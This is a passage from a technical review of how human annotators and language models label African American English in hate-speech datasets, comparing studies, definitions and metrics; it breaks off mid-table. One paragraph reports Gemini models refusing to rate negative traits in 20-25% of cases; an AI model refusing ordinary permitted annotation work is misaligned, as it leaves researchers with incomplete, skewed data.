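*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each written in an SAE and an AAE version. The AAE versions had features such as the habitual "be", "ain't" and a dropped "is" or "are". The table shows how much more or less often the models answered "yes" for the AAE version, averaged over all 19.

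| Question | Gap, AAE minus SAE | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 points | 19 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 points | 19 | 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 points | 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 points | 16 | 11 |
| Angry | +15.3 points | 19 | 9 |
| Toxic | +9.1 points | 18 | – |

The gap for toxicity is the smallest in the table, equivalent to fewer than two of the 20 messages changing from "no" to "yes". Each model repeated the task 50 times, but on the same messages, so a few oddly worded ones could push all the models' results in the same direction. The agreement of 18 out of 19 models is also weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, because the models were probably trained on much of the same text. Still, the gap is hard to defend. Someone might argue that a model rating "professional tone" is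 just predicting how employers would react, but that argument doesn't excuse rating a message toxic in one dialect and harmless in the other.

Törnberg's AAE versions differ from the SAE ones mainly in grammar and spelling, so large language models may be sensitive to features that the older classifiers tested by Harris and colleagues mostly ignored.

Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, measured how often cues about a speaker change a model's hate-speech judgement. They tested three large language models and one smaller one with five linguistic identities. They either added a phrase naming the speaker's linguistic identity or wrote features of the dialect into the text. Dialect features changed the label more often than the explicit phrase, and larger models changed their labels less often.

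This measures inconsistency rather than bias, because a label can change in either direction. A model that moved ten texts from "hateful" to "harmless" and ten the other way would score the same as one that moved twenty texts to "hateful". Larger models may label more consistently and still be biased. Törnberg tested GPT-5 and its smaller versions, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and all three rated the AAE messages as angrier.

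Both experiments used texts to which researchers had added dialect features, and such texts only roughly match the way people write. FuzzE, which estimates a classifier's fairness towards AAE from a dataset written only in SAE, produced estimates that correlated only moderately with results on real AAE. Developers have released newer models since Törnberg's experiment, and neither experiment shows how those would label AAE.

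### Opposite effects of naming the dialect

Okpala and Cheng also told the models which dialect a tweet was in. This made the models give AAE tweets negative labels more often, whereas Sap et al. had found that human annotators who knew the dialect called AAE tweets offensive less often.

The instructions may explain the difference. The human annotators received hints about harmless words, which a prompt that only names the dialect leaves out. One could test this by giving a model the annotators' instructions and checking whether it flags fewer AAE tweets. Hou's results offer some indirect support, since GPT-4 flagged fewer harmless tweets when it had detailed instructions.

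Another possibility is that naming the dialect triggers negative stereotypes that the model learned in training. There is good evidence that these stereotypes exist. Black Enterprise reported on a study in which language models were more likely to suggest less prestigious jobs and criminal convictions for speakers of AAE, and Törnberg's results for education and intelligence are similar. But these experiments used text written in the dialect and did not name it. Malik and colleagues did test naming an identity, which changed labels less often than dialect features did.

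In a second experiment, Törnberg inserted first names into otherwise identical biographies. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average, although the same models gave AAE texts far lower ratings for hireability. Törnberg suggests that developers trained the models against discrimination by name because auditors can easily spot it. The correction seems to have been narrow, since 18 of the models still rated people with Black names as more aggressive, although the average gap was only 1.2 points and the difference was statistically significant for just one model.

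This is relevant to a third explanation, that some of the human annotators wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Models lack that motive, but their training can produce similar behaviour, as the hiring results show. If that training had covered judgements of toxicity, naming the dialect might have made GPT-4 and Llama-3 more lenient.

The effect may also have little to do with AAE. Words about race and dialect often appear near discussions of hate speech, so any mention of them in a prompt might make the label "hate" more likely. To test this, one could also name the dialect of SAE tweets, or name an unrelated regional dialect. If negative labels rise in those cases as well, the cause is naming a dialect at all.

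The explanation based on stereotypes has the most experimental evidence, but that evidence is indirect. Developers using GPT-4 or Llama-3 should not assume that adding dialect labels to the prompt will work as it did with human annotators.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under a written rule

Hou gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 400 Davidson tweets that the human annotators had judged. In one condition, the models were simply asked whether each tweet was toxic or offensive. In the other, they applied Hou's two-part rule on aggression and direction, using prompts that split the task into steps and included examples of aggressive expressions.

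With the plain question, GPT-4 had Cohen's kappas of 0.20 and 0.28 with the two people who had answered it. With the rule, GPT-4 had kappas of 0.53 and 0.61 with the two people trained to apply it. GPT-3.5 improved less, from 0.31 and 0.35 to 0.40 with both. The two trained people had a kappa of 0.75 with each other. Hou concludes that language models are a workable alternative when trained annotators are not available.

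Kappa weights missed insults and false alarms equally, but for AAE the false alarms matter most. Hou does not list them, but they can be calculated from the published kappas and agreement rates. The last column shows how many of the tweets that a human annotator called harmless were flagged by the model, or by the other annotator, with one figure for each of the two people in that condition.

| Labels | Toxic, out of 400 | Share of "harmless" tweets flagged |
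|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 328 | 66% and 61% |
| GPT-4, plain question | 363 | 80% and 75% |
| People, plain question | 216 and 266 | 39% and 16% |
| GPT-3.5, rule | 365 | 65% and 65% |
| GPT-4, rule | 343 | 47% and 39% |
| People, rule | 325 and 329 | 23% and 18% |

Without the rule, GPT-4 flagged at least three quarters of the tweets that a person had found harmless. The rule cut that share nearly in half, but it was still about twice as high as when one trained person judged tweets that another had found harmless. For GPT-3.5, the rule made almost no difference to this share. In every comparison, most disagreements between a model and a person were over tweets that only the model flagged.

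GPT-4 also applied the rule less reliably than its final labels suggest. Its aggression scores matched those of the two trained annotators on 62.5% and 66.5% of tweets, while the annotators matched each other on 90.75%. Many of these errors don't affect the label, because mild and intense aggression count equally once a tweet has a target.

Hou then had both models label a new collection of about 1,940 posts, including 295 Reddit posts in AAE, and trained small classifiers on the results. A RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-4's labels had F1 scores, averaged over toxic and harmless tweets, of 0.84 and 0.86 against the two trained annotators' labels. One trained on 2,438 Davidson tweets with their original labels scored 0.73 and 0.74. The comparison favours GPT-4's labels because they follow the same rule as the test labels, while the original Davidson labels don't. Hou gives no separate results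 for the AAE posts, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the rule made machine labels fairer to AAE.

Hou's best argument for using models is that they have learned from far more varieties of English than any annotator could, which gives them an advantage over someone like the marketing student. But a model can recognise a dialect and still judge it harshly, as Törnberg's results show for later models.

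### Personas

Some researchers try to get a wider range of judgements by telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) had two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, label the 571 posts from the second annotator study by Sap and colleagues. They added 1,000 short descriptions of people to the prompt, one at a time.

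The personas changed the labels more than random variation did, and the effects were stable. When the researchers ran selected personas 30 more times, those that had agreed most with the human majority still did. On average, though, personas didn't bring the labels much closer to the human ones. Mistral generally agreed with people more without a persona, and Qwen agreed with them only slightly less without one.

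Fröhling and colleagues also designed a test for AAE in which they inserted the word "black" or "conservative" into personas with no stated ethnicity or politics, then asked for toxicity ratings of AAE and anti-Black posts. In the human study, Black and white annotators had not differed significantly on AAE, although researchers had expected Black annotators to be more lenient. A "black" persona that was more lenient towards AAE would therefore match the researchers' expectation rather than their finding.

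Giorgi and colleagues compared personas with a much larger set of human judgements, 135,556 labels from 8,472 people. They used open models of up to about 11 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B. The personas were biased, but their biases differed significantly from those of the people they were meant to imitate. *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) also found annotator bias in language models. With models of that generation, personas can vary the labels but are a poor substitute for in-group annotators.

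### Labels from several models combined

Combining models might cancel out their individual errors. Dang and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, which are all older and much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Each model gave every text a probability of being hateful, and the researchers combined the results in three ways:

- With voting, a text counts as hateful if at least two of the four models call it hateful.
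- With averaging, the label with the higher mean probability wins.
- With learned weighting, a separate small model learns from seven human-labelled datasets how far to trust each of the four.

They then trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the combined labels and tested it on 16 datasets in four languages. Its F1 was 56.5 with voting, 56.9 with averaging and 63.1 with learned weighting, compared with 54.8 when trained on human labels alone. Its F1 was highest, at 65.4, when it was trained on both human labels and the labels combined by learned weighting. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, gained only 0.6 points from the same combination.

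Dang and colleagues explain that voting and averaging amplify any bias the models share. Models appear to share a bias against AAE, since many of those Törnberg tested rated it as more toxic, so adding more models may just make a wrong label look more certain. Learned weighting can correct a shared bias, but only towards the human labels it was trained on, so if those labels are unfair to AAE, the weighted results will be too.

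The F1 scores aren't enough to settle this, because one of the largest gains, 25 points, was on the Davidson dataset, where a classifier can raise its score by repeating the original annotators' mistakes.

### What a validation set would need

Researchers often check machine labels against a small sample of human ones. Törnberg argues that this check is unlikely to reveal dialect bias. The Founta data support this argument. A random sample of 500 tweets from the dataset would include about seven in AAE, so a model could mislabel all seven and its overall agreement with the human labels would fall by only 1.4 percentage points.

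A useful validation set would therefore contain far more AAE than a random sample does. Estimating a false positive rate of around 20% to within five points takes roughly 250 harmless AAE tweets, compared with the 17 in Halevy's Founta test set. Comparing that rate with the rate for SAE takes about as many harmless SAE tweets. The AAE tweets should come from the everyday posts of people who say they speak AAE, since keyword searches and word-based dialect models both tend to select unusual tweets. The set also needs real threats and insults in AAE, because otherwise a model that labelled everything harmless would get a perfect score.

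In a study of emotion by Dorn and colleagues, only African American speakers of AAE determined the reference labels for tweets with many AAE features. They call these labels "silver" rather than gold because perceptions of emotion are subjective. A toxicity set could use the same approach, with a written rule and more than three speakers. It should keep each person's answer, because Black annotators often disagree about reclaimed slurs, and a model shouldn't lose points for choosing either side when annotators are evenly split.

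People should write SAE versions of some of the tweets so that researchers can separate the effect of dialect from that of content. Twenty messages are too few for this, because each one changes the result by five percentage points.

Relabelling projects also need to count refusals. The three Gemini models in Törnberg's dialect experiment gave usable answers only 75% to 80% of the time, mostly because they refused questions about negative traits, and the analysis excluded the missing answers. Tweets that a model refused to label would either keep their old labels or drop out of the dataset. If a model refuses more often when a tweet contains a reclaimed slur, the project would miss many of the tweets it was meant to correct.

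Developers should write and adjust their prompts on tweets outside the test set, then test the original human labels the same way as the machine labels. A model that still overflags AAE may be worth using if the existing labels overflag it more. Developers have to repeat the test for every new model and every change to the prompt, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responded quite differently to the same rule.

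## Comparisons of definitions and labels across datasets

Testing human labels against machine labels only makes sense if both follow the same definition, and the common datasets do not share one. *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) counts 47 different labels in 69 datasets and reports that only about two thirds of datasets come with definitions, guidelines, examples and a measure of annotator agreement. Some labels would still conflict under a shared definition, because people apply it differently and make careless mistakes.

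### Four points on which definitions differ

According to Bäumler and colleagues, definitions of hate speech usually focus on the speaker's intention, the message's content or its effect on the victim. Annotators who see only a tweet can judge its content but have to guess the intention and effect. The table compares the written definitions used for three of the four Twitter datasets.

| Label | Must it target a protected group? | Does intent count? | Slurs and in-group use | Is profanity enough? |
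|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, "racist" or "sexist" | Most criteria require a minority target, but the one on slurs does not | No | One sexist or racial slur is enough, whoever uses it | No, unless it is a slur |
| Davidson, "hate speech" | Any targeted group | Yes, but expressing hatred also qualifies | One word is not enough, and everyday in-group use does not count | No |
| Founta, "hateful" | Attributes such as race, religion or gender | Yes, but expressing hatred also qualifies | Not mentioned | No |
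| Founta, "abusive" | No | No | Not mentioned | Nearly: it must be strongly impolite, rude or hurtful |

The Davidson dataset also has the label "offensive", for language that is offensive but not hate speech. The 2017 paper by Davidson and colleagues does not define this label separately, but it gives three examples of language that people often mistake for hate speech: African Americans using the "-a" variant of the n-word, people quoting rap lyrics, and teenagers using homophobic slurs while playing video games. Founta and colleagues report that the aim for the Golbeck dataset was to label only "the worst of the worst" as harassment, so profanity alone should not qualify.

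In an invented post in African American English (AAE), a woman writes about her friends: "My b\*tches stay late but I love them." Here "stay late" means "are always late."

- Under Waseem and Hovy's criteria, the post is sexist because it contains a sexist slur.
- Under Davidson's definition, it is not hate speech, since the writer neither hates nor wants to insult anyone. Crowdworkers would probably call it offensive because of the word.
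- Under Founta's definitions, it is not hateful, but an annotator could call it abusive because it combines profanity with strong emotion. Another might well choose "normal".
- In the Golbeck dataset, it would count as non-harassment.

A developer who merged the four datasets and mapped "sexist", "offensive" and "abusive" to "toxic" could end up with three copies of this post labelled toxic and one labelled harmless, even if no annotator had made a mistake. This assumes that the annotators followed the written criteria literally. Waseem and Hovy note that their data includes tweets that contain clearly offensive words but are not offensive in context, so they may have made exceptions to their own rule about slurs.

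The definitions differ on which groups are protected. For example, a post that says "All white people are trash" fits Davidson's and Founta's definitions of hate speech, but it probably meets none of Waseem and Hovy's criteria because it does not attack a minority and contains no slur. Newer datasets also differ. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) shows that one of four more recent datasets explicitly excludes attacks on people for being white, male or heterosexual, while another covers hostility based on any innate characteristic. The annotation instructions for a third, HateXplain, are unpublished.

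### Label names and what they cover

*Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) tested whether labels with similar names cover similar texts. It compared six English datasets: Waseem and Hovy's, Davidson's, AMI (tweets about women, some of them misogynous), HatEval (tweets about immigrants and women), TRAC (Facebook posts labelled for aggression) and Toxkaggle (about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that Google's Jigsaw unit released for a competition).

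The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers that reflects how people use it. They averaged these lists over the words in each message and then over all messages with the same label. If two labels have similar averages, their messages use similar language.

Some labels matched despite having different names. Davidson's "hate speech" was closest to Toxkaggle's "identity hate", and AMI's "misogynous" was close to Davidson's "offensive". Other labels had names with similar meanings but did not match well. Davidson's "hate speech" was far from Waseem and Hovy's racist and sexist tweets, which many researchers also call hate speech. Waseem and Hovy's "sexism" was closer to Toxkaggle's "toxic" than to AMI's "misogynous". "Aggression" in TRAC and "toxic" in Toxkaggle are both umbrella terms for bad behaviour online, but they were not close either.

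Fortuna and colleagues conclude that differing definitions make most public datasets incompatible. The distances between the datasets' averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they also reflect topic. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the sexist tweets are often about a cooking show and the racist ones about Islam, so its averages would differ from Davidson's even if the same people had labelled both datasets under one definition.

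The same problem affects a second measure, the average distance between messages that share a label. By this measure, Waseem and Hovy's "racism" was the most uniform category and Davidson's "hate speech" was the most varied. Fortuna and colleagues take uniformity as a sign that a category is well defined, but nine users wrote all of the racist tweets, so the tweets could be similar because those users repeated themselves.

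The researchers also ran Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, on all six datasets. It had a higher F1 for toxicity on the Davidson tweets than on Toxkaggle, although Jigsaw had built it around the same categories as Toxkaggle. Differences in definitions may contribute to this gap, but so does the share of toxic texts, which is 83% in the Davidson data and about 10% in Toxkaggle. A classifier that caught 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones would have an F1 of about 0.88 if 83% of the texts were toxic and 0.59 if 10% were.

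The comparison is still a useful warning against merging datasets by label name, because it shows that texts with the same label can differ a great deal. It cannot show how much of that difference comes from how each dataset defines the label. To measure that, researchers need similar or identical texts that received different labels.

### Similar tweets with different labels

Awal and colleagues looked for such cases within single datasets, in two steps:

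1. They trained five classifiers on a dataset, always testing them on tweets left out of training. If at least three of the five got a tweet wrong, they called it contentious.
2. For each contentious tweet, they searched the same dataset for its nearest neighbour, meaning the tweet with the most similar words. Rare words counted for more than common ones. If the two tweets had different labels, they flagged a possible inconsistency.

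In the Davidson data, 934 of the 1,430 hate tweets were contentious, and 760 of these (81%) had a nearest neighbour labelled "offensive". Choosing the neighbours at random would give nearly the same result, because 77% of all tweets in the dataset are labelled offensive. The 81% figure is therefore not strong evidence that annotators confused the two labels. The table compares the neighbours of contentious hate tweets with each dataset as a whole, using the counts that Awal and colleagues published.

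| Label | Davidson: neighbours of hate tweets | Davidson: all tweets | Founta: neighbours of hate tweets | Founta: all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or abusive | 81% | 77% | 50% | 27% |
| Hate | 14% | 6% | 12% | 5% |
| Neither or normal | 4% | 17% | 36% | 54% |
| Spam | – | – | 2% | 14% |

In the Davidson data, neighbours of hate tweets are labelled hate more than twice as often as tweets in general, which suggests that annotators were at least somewhat consistent. The Founta data is more concerning because "abusive" neighbours are nearly twice as common as chance would predict.

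Even that excess is hard to interpret. The first step selects hate tweets that classifiers mislabel, often because they share words with tweets under another label. The second step searches for tweets that share words with the selected ones, so it is likely to find tweets with a different label. Tweets with similar wording can also deserve different labels. Awal and colleagues illustrate their method with "You are such a b\*tch", labelled hate, and "Don't be such a b\*tch", labelled offensive, but the first is an insult and the second could be advice.

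Comparing the labels on identical tweets avoids these problems. Awal and colleagues found that more than 10% of the tweets in the larger release of Founta and colleagues' dataset were retweets, and that most of these had inconsistent labels. Founta and colleagues had written that they dropped retweets without new content. One copy of a tweet about casting trans boys to play trans boys was labelled "hate" and another "normal". A tweet in which the writer admits to being annoying was labelled "normal" in one copy and "abusive" in another.

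Differences in wording, topic or written definition can't explain these conflicts, and annotators can produce them without being careless. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a tweet abusive and 40% would call it normal. If two groups of five each vote on a copy, their majorities will differ about 43% of the time. If 90% would call the tweet abusive, the majorities will differ less than 2% of the time. Conflicting labels are therefore mostly a sign of borderline tweets, for which a single label doesn't show how divided people are.

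### Relabelling texts from several datasets

A more direct approach is to take texts from several datasets and have the same people relabel them under the same rules. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, did this with 100 texts each from HateXplain, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains many offensive jokes, and a set of 1.8 million comments released by Jigsaw. The five researchers did the relabelling themselves, although only three of them labelled the SBIC texts in the main comparison. They gave every text three labels:

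- The word-only label, which they call "strict", is "offensive" if the text contains any word the annotator finds offensive. Their guidelines count even abbreviations such as "lmao".
- The relaxed label depends on whether the annotator can imagine the text being toxic, with or without offensive words.
- The in-group label depends on whether the text would be offensive if its author belonged to the group it is about.

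The table shows how often the majority label matched the dataset's original label. The kappas in brackets correct for chance agreement and were calculated for this report from the paper's published counts.

| New label | HateXplain | SBIC | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-only | 77% (0.50) | 54% (0.12) | 91% (0.27) |
| Relaxed | 80% (0.58) | 86% (0.73) | 92% (0.46) |
| In-group | 78% (0.55) | 84% (0.69) | 92% (0.46) |

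The effect of the definition is clearest in the SBIC results. The same people read the same texts, but their agreement with the original labels fell from 86% to 54% when they judged only the words. Many SBIC jokes are cruel but contain no offensive words. The high agreement on the Jigsaw comments means little, because 91 of the 100 were originally labelled harmless. Someone who marked them all harmless without reading them would also have scored 91%.

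The in-group label matched the relaxed label on at least 96% of texts in every dataset, so imagining an in-group author changed very little. This probably reflects the sample more than in-group speech, since few of the 300 texts are likely to contain reclaimed words. One relevant SBIC post, written in AAE, uses a form of the n-word for a man and complains that he only ever asks the writer to come over. Both the original and word-only labels mark it as offensive. Arhin and colleagues call it easy to classify by its keywords, though a word-only rule makes such posts easy to label by ignoring what they mean.

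In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) ran a larger study in which crowdworkers in the United States labelled 1,000 texts from the Davidson, TRAC and Toxkaggle datasets under one of five definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, or a catch-all category covering all four. The definition of "hateful" was Davidson's, and the definition of "abusive" was based on Founta's.

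Agreement among workers was generally low. Even the two definitions that gave the most consistent results, "toxic" and the catch-all, had a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5. Using a dataset's original concept did not improve agreement, as workers labelled the tweets from Davidson's hate-speech sample more consistently for toxicity than for hate speech. It is unclear from the study's description whether workers labelled every text under all five definitions, so some of the differences between definitions may come from differences in the texts.

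Korre and colleagues also trained a BERT classifier on the original labels of Davidson's hate-speech sample. On held-out tweets, its predictions matched the original labels 82% of the time but the new "hateful" labels only 64% of the time. Since the definition was the same, most of the drop must come from how people applied it. This evidence is indirect and comes from at most 250 tweets. The researchers do not report how often the old and new labels matched.

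*Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) describes a smaller effort in which three annotators relabelled a Twitter hate-speech dataset using the United Nations definition. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.52, compared with 0.68 for judging a writer's stance on an issue. When they disagreed, they looked up more information about the user and talked until they reached a consensus. This may settle what an ambiguous tweet means, but annotators need to know who wrote it.

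Paschalides and colleagues used language models to test how closely labels follow definitions. Seven models classified texts from four datasets, once without a definition and once with the dataset's definition and a description of each label. Adding the definition and descriptions changed up to 28% of a model's predictions. Agreement with the dataset's labels rose significantly in eight of the 28 pairings of model and dataset, fell significantly in eight and showed no clear change in twelve.

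If annotators had followed the written definitions closely, giving those definitions to the models should have helped more often. But the models may have misapplied them, and for HateXplain the researchers had to substitute Davidson's definition. When given definitions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved an F1, averaged over hateful and other texts, of 0.98 on HateCheck's purpose-written sentences and 0.68 on a set of real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. The model can evidently apply a definition to simple cases. Its lower score on real comments could be due to harder texts, labels that depart from the definition, or both.

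### Disagreement over definitions, application and plain error

These studies mix three sources of inconsistency that call for different remedies.

People disagree over the definition when they understand a post in the same way but follow different rules. The invented post about late friends and the drop in agreement on SBIC are both examples. Hiring more or better annotators does not resolve these disagreements, because each label is correct under its own rule. Someone has to choose a rule and relabel the texts, or keep the labels separate.

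People can also share a definition and disagree about how to apply it. Waseem and Hovy used the same criteria as the student who reviewed their labels, and 85% of the disagreements were about sexism. The researchers labelled a tweet about "horrible #lemontarts" on the cooking show as sexist, and the student did not. In the Davidson data, a majority of crowdworkers chose "hate speech" for 5% of tweets, but they were unanimous for only 1.3%, or about a quarter of those. They were unanimous for about 70% of the tweets that a majority labelled "offensive".

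A short definition does little to reduce disagreement between annotators, as Röttger's experiment showed. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, found that showing people a definition moved their opinions towards it but did not make their ratings more reliable. Detailed rules help more, but some variation will remain, because the same person may label a text differently at different times. When Arhin's team relabelled the SBIC texts at least a week later, their new labels matched their old ones only about 86% to 91% of the time on average.

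A plain error is a label the annotator would presumably withdraw on a second look. Davidson and colleagues found one tweet labelled hate speech that only says curiosity is a "b\*tch", and another that calls the Washington Redskins' name racist. They suspect that annotators skimmed these tweets. Toxkaggle contains 317 comments labelled "obscene" and 301 labelled "insult" that lack the label "toxic", although both are meant to be types of toxicity. Checking for contradictions or getting a second opinion can catch many such mistakes.

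Davidson and colleagues found that crowdworkers treated racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive, although the definition of hate speech covers any targeted group. If nearly all workers do this, rather than one by mistake, the dataset in effect follows an unwritten definition that leaves out much sexist abuse.

Misreading AAE also falls between application and error. An annotator who takes "his ass" for an insult may apply the definition correctly to a meaning the writer never intended, but the label is still wrong. Unlike a slip caused by skimming, this mistake doesn't cancel out when five people vote, because most of them may misread the phrase in the same way. Their labels would then be consistent, so a search for inconsistencies would not find the mistake.

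### Conflicts between a fairer AAE dataset and older ones

Suppose AAE speakers labelled a new collection of everyday AAE tweets under a rule that exempts friendly swearing and in-group use. Their labels could be fairer than any in the older datasets and still conflict with them for all the reasons above. They would call the post about late friends harmless because their rule differs from Waseem and Hovy's. They would also recognise phrases that earlier annotators misread, so their labels would differ even under the old rules.

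Differences in local knowledge can produce the same conflict outside the United States. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of "Paki", a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom. Annotators from the two countries could each label the word correctly for their own country and still contradict each other. English hate-speech datasets seldom record where the writers and annotators come from, so a developer who finds such a contradiction often cannot tell what caused it.

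Combining old and new AAE data could undo much of the new data's benefit. By Halevy's count, the Davidson data has 4,878 AAE tweets, 98% of them labelled toxic. If a developer added 5,000 new AAE tweets, 10% of them labelled toxic, about 53% of all the AAE tweets would be labelled toxic. A classifier might learn to flag AAE roughly half the time, or to recognise which dataset a tweet came from, for example by its Hatebase terms. Either way, it would not learn the new annotators' standard, and the conflicting labels could also lower its accuracy.

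Tests on older labels would make the new dataset look worse than it is, as they do with relabelled data. Awal and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. If someone corrected a single AAE tweet in the Davidson data to "neither", most of its nearest neighbours would still be labelled "offensive", so the method could flag the corrected label as suspicious.

New labels that conflict with older ones are not necessarily better, because careless or overly lenient annotators would also produce conflicts. Paschalides and colleagues recommend labelling the same texts under several definitions, with a separate label for each criterion. For AAE, the new annotators could relabel a few hundred tweets from the Davidson dataset twice, once under Davidson's definition and once under their own. Differences between their two sets of labels would mostly come from the definitions. When their label under Davidson's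 definition differed from the original label, they could explain how they read the tweet. These explanations would help distinguish misread dialect from borderline cases and from the new annotators' own mistakes.

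## Experiments with broad and strict labels on merged datasets

A broad label might avoid some of these conflicts. Annotators who disagree about whether an insult is hateful or only offensive would probably both call it toxic, so merging datasets under "toxic" should produce fewer contradictions than merging them under "hate speech". Halevy and colleagues tried both, and BERT learned the broad label much better, but it also flagged African American English (AAE) nearly three times as often as Standard American English (SAE). The two merged datasets differ in more than the breadth of their labels, so that alone may not explain either result.

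### The Toxic and Hate datasets

Halevy and colleagues combined tweets from the four Twitter datasets into two datasets, called Toxic and Hate. The table shows which labels they counted as positive, meaning toxic or hateful, and how many tweets had them.

| Source | Positive in Toxic | Positive in Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | hate speech, offensive: 20,620 | hate speech: 1,430 |
| Founta | hateful, abusive: 24,821 | hateful: 4,119 |
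| Waseem and Hovy | racist, sexist: 3,360 | racist, sexist: 3,360 |
| Golbeck | harassment: 4,760 | not used |
| Merged dataset | 52,679 of 134,457 (39.2%) | 8,710 of 123,886 (7.0%) |

Toxic and Hate share most of their texts. A Davidson tweet labelled "offensive" is a positive example in Toxic and a negative one in Hate.

The researchers took only the racist and sexist tweets from Waseem and Hovy's dataset and left out the harmless ones. They worried about the dataset's narrow topics and few authors, but argued that merging it with others largely solves the problem. The merge may instead make the problem worse, because if every training tweet about the Australian cooking show is positive, a classifier can get such tweets right by recognising the show. The test tweets come from the same merged data, so this shortcut also improves test scores. It matters more for Hate, where Waseem and Hovy's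 tweets make up about 39% of the positives, than for Toxic, where they make up about 6%.

The printed totals do not add up either. For the Davidson data, the paper gives a total of 22,050, the sum of the toxic and hate counts, which counts the hateful tweets twice and leaves out the harmless ones. With the correct figure of 24,783, the sources of Toxic come to slightly more than its printed total, and duplicates could explain the difference. The sources of Hate come to about 115,500, which is over 8,000 fewer than its printed total and too few for duplicates to be the cause. This error probably doesn't affect the results much, since the smaller total would only raise the share of hateful tweets from 7.0% to 7.5%.

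### Accuracy and F1

The table gives BERT's results. The last two rows are calculated from the error rates that Halevy and colleagues report separately for AAE and SAE.

| Measure | Toxic | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.890 | 0.522 |
| Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.943 |
| Accuracy of calling every tweet negative | 0.608 | 0.930 |
| Positive tweets found | 86% | 47% |
| Negative tweets flagged | 4.7% | 2.5% |

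BERT's accuracy is higher on Hate, where it misses more than half of the positives. Because 93% of the tweets are negative, a program that labelled every tweet harmless would have an accuracy of 93% without finding any hate speech. MinDiff, which is meant to equalise scores between dialects, came close to this, with an accuracy of 0.930 and an F1 of 0.079 on Hate.

Halevy and colleagues interpret the gap in F1 as a sign that labels for toxicity are more consistent across the datasets than labels for hate. They advise people who merge datasets to choose the more general definition. But F1 does not measure agreement between annotators, and it falls when positives become rarer even if the classifier is just as good at telling the two classes apart.

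### How much of the gap rarity explains

Let $\pi$ be the share of positive tweets, $t$ the share of positives that the classifier finds, and $f$ its false positive rate. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi t}{\pi(1+t) + (1-\pi)f}$$

The following hypothetical calculation assumes that BERT keeps its error rates from Toxic ($t = 0.86$, $f = 0.047$) while the share of positives changes.

1. With 39.2% positives, 1,000 tweets include 392 toxic ones. BERT finds 337 of them and wrongly flags 29 others. F1 is 0.89, as in the experiment.
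2. With 7.0% positives, 1,000 tweets include 70 toxic ones. BERT finds 60 and wrongly flags 44. F1 is 0.69.

Even if BERT made errors at the same rates in both cases, its precision would fall from 92% to 58%, because there are more harmless tweets to flag by mistake and fewer toxic ones to find. That would lower F1 from 0.89 to 0.69, a little over half of the drop. The rest of the drop, to 0.52, comes from BERT making more errors on Hate.

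This split depends on which error rates are used. With BERT's error rates from Hate, F1 would be 0.62 at 39.2% positives and 0.52 at 7.0%, so the rarity of positives would account for only about a quarter of the drop. Overall, rarity explains roughly a quarter to a half of the drop.

Rarity can also change the error rates themselves. A classifier that rarely sees hate speech in training predicts it less readily, which lowers false alarms and raises misses. BERT does flag fewer negatives on Hate than on Toxic (2.5% against 4.7%), but this difference is too small to explain all the misses. Suppose the scores of positive and negative tweets follow bell curves of equal width, a common simplification. If the Toxic classifier's threshold were raised until it flagged only 2.5% of negatives, it would still find about 78% of positives, compared with the 47% BERT found on Hate.

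### Possible causes of the remaining errors

BERT might make more errors on Hate because the sources label hate speech inconsistently, because hate is harder to recognise than toxicity, or because there are too few positive examples to learn from.

Conflicts between datasets are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because strict labels are harder to learn within a single dataset too. In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) trained BERT on the Davidson data with its three original labels and got a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 0.77. When they merged hate speech and offensive language into one label, macro-F1 rose to 0.94. On the Founta data, it was 0.70 with four labels and 0.93 with two. Some of this improvement comes from having fewer labels to confuse, and one of Founta's four labels was "spam",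 which has nothing to do with hate.

In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) made the task easier in another way. They kept the strict label but dropped every tweet labelled "offensive" or "abusive", so their classifiers only had to tell hate speech from harmless tweets. Like Halevy's, their data has 1,430 hateful tweets from Davidson and 4,119 from Founta. RoBERTa's macro-F1 was 0.93 on Davidson and 0.81 on Founta.

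The next table compares these results with Halevy's. Bourgeade and colleagues do not report F1 for the hateful class, so their two figures are estimates from macro-F1 that assume equal numbers of misses and false alarms. The last column shows the F1 BERT would get at each share of positives if its error rates were the same as on Toxic.

| Dataset | Share of positives | F1 for positives | F1 expected from rarity alone |
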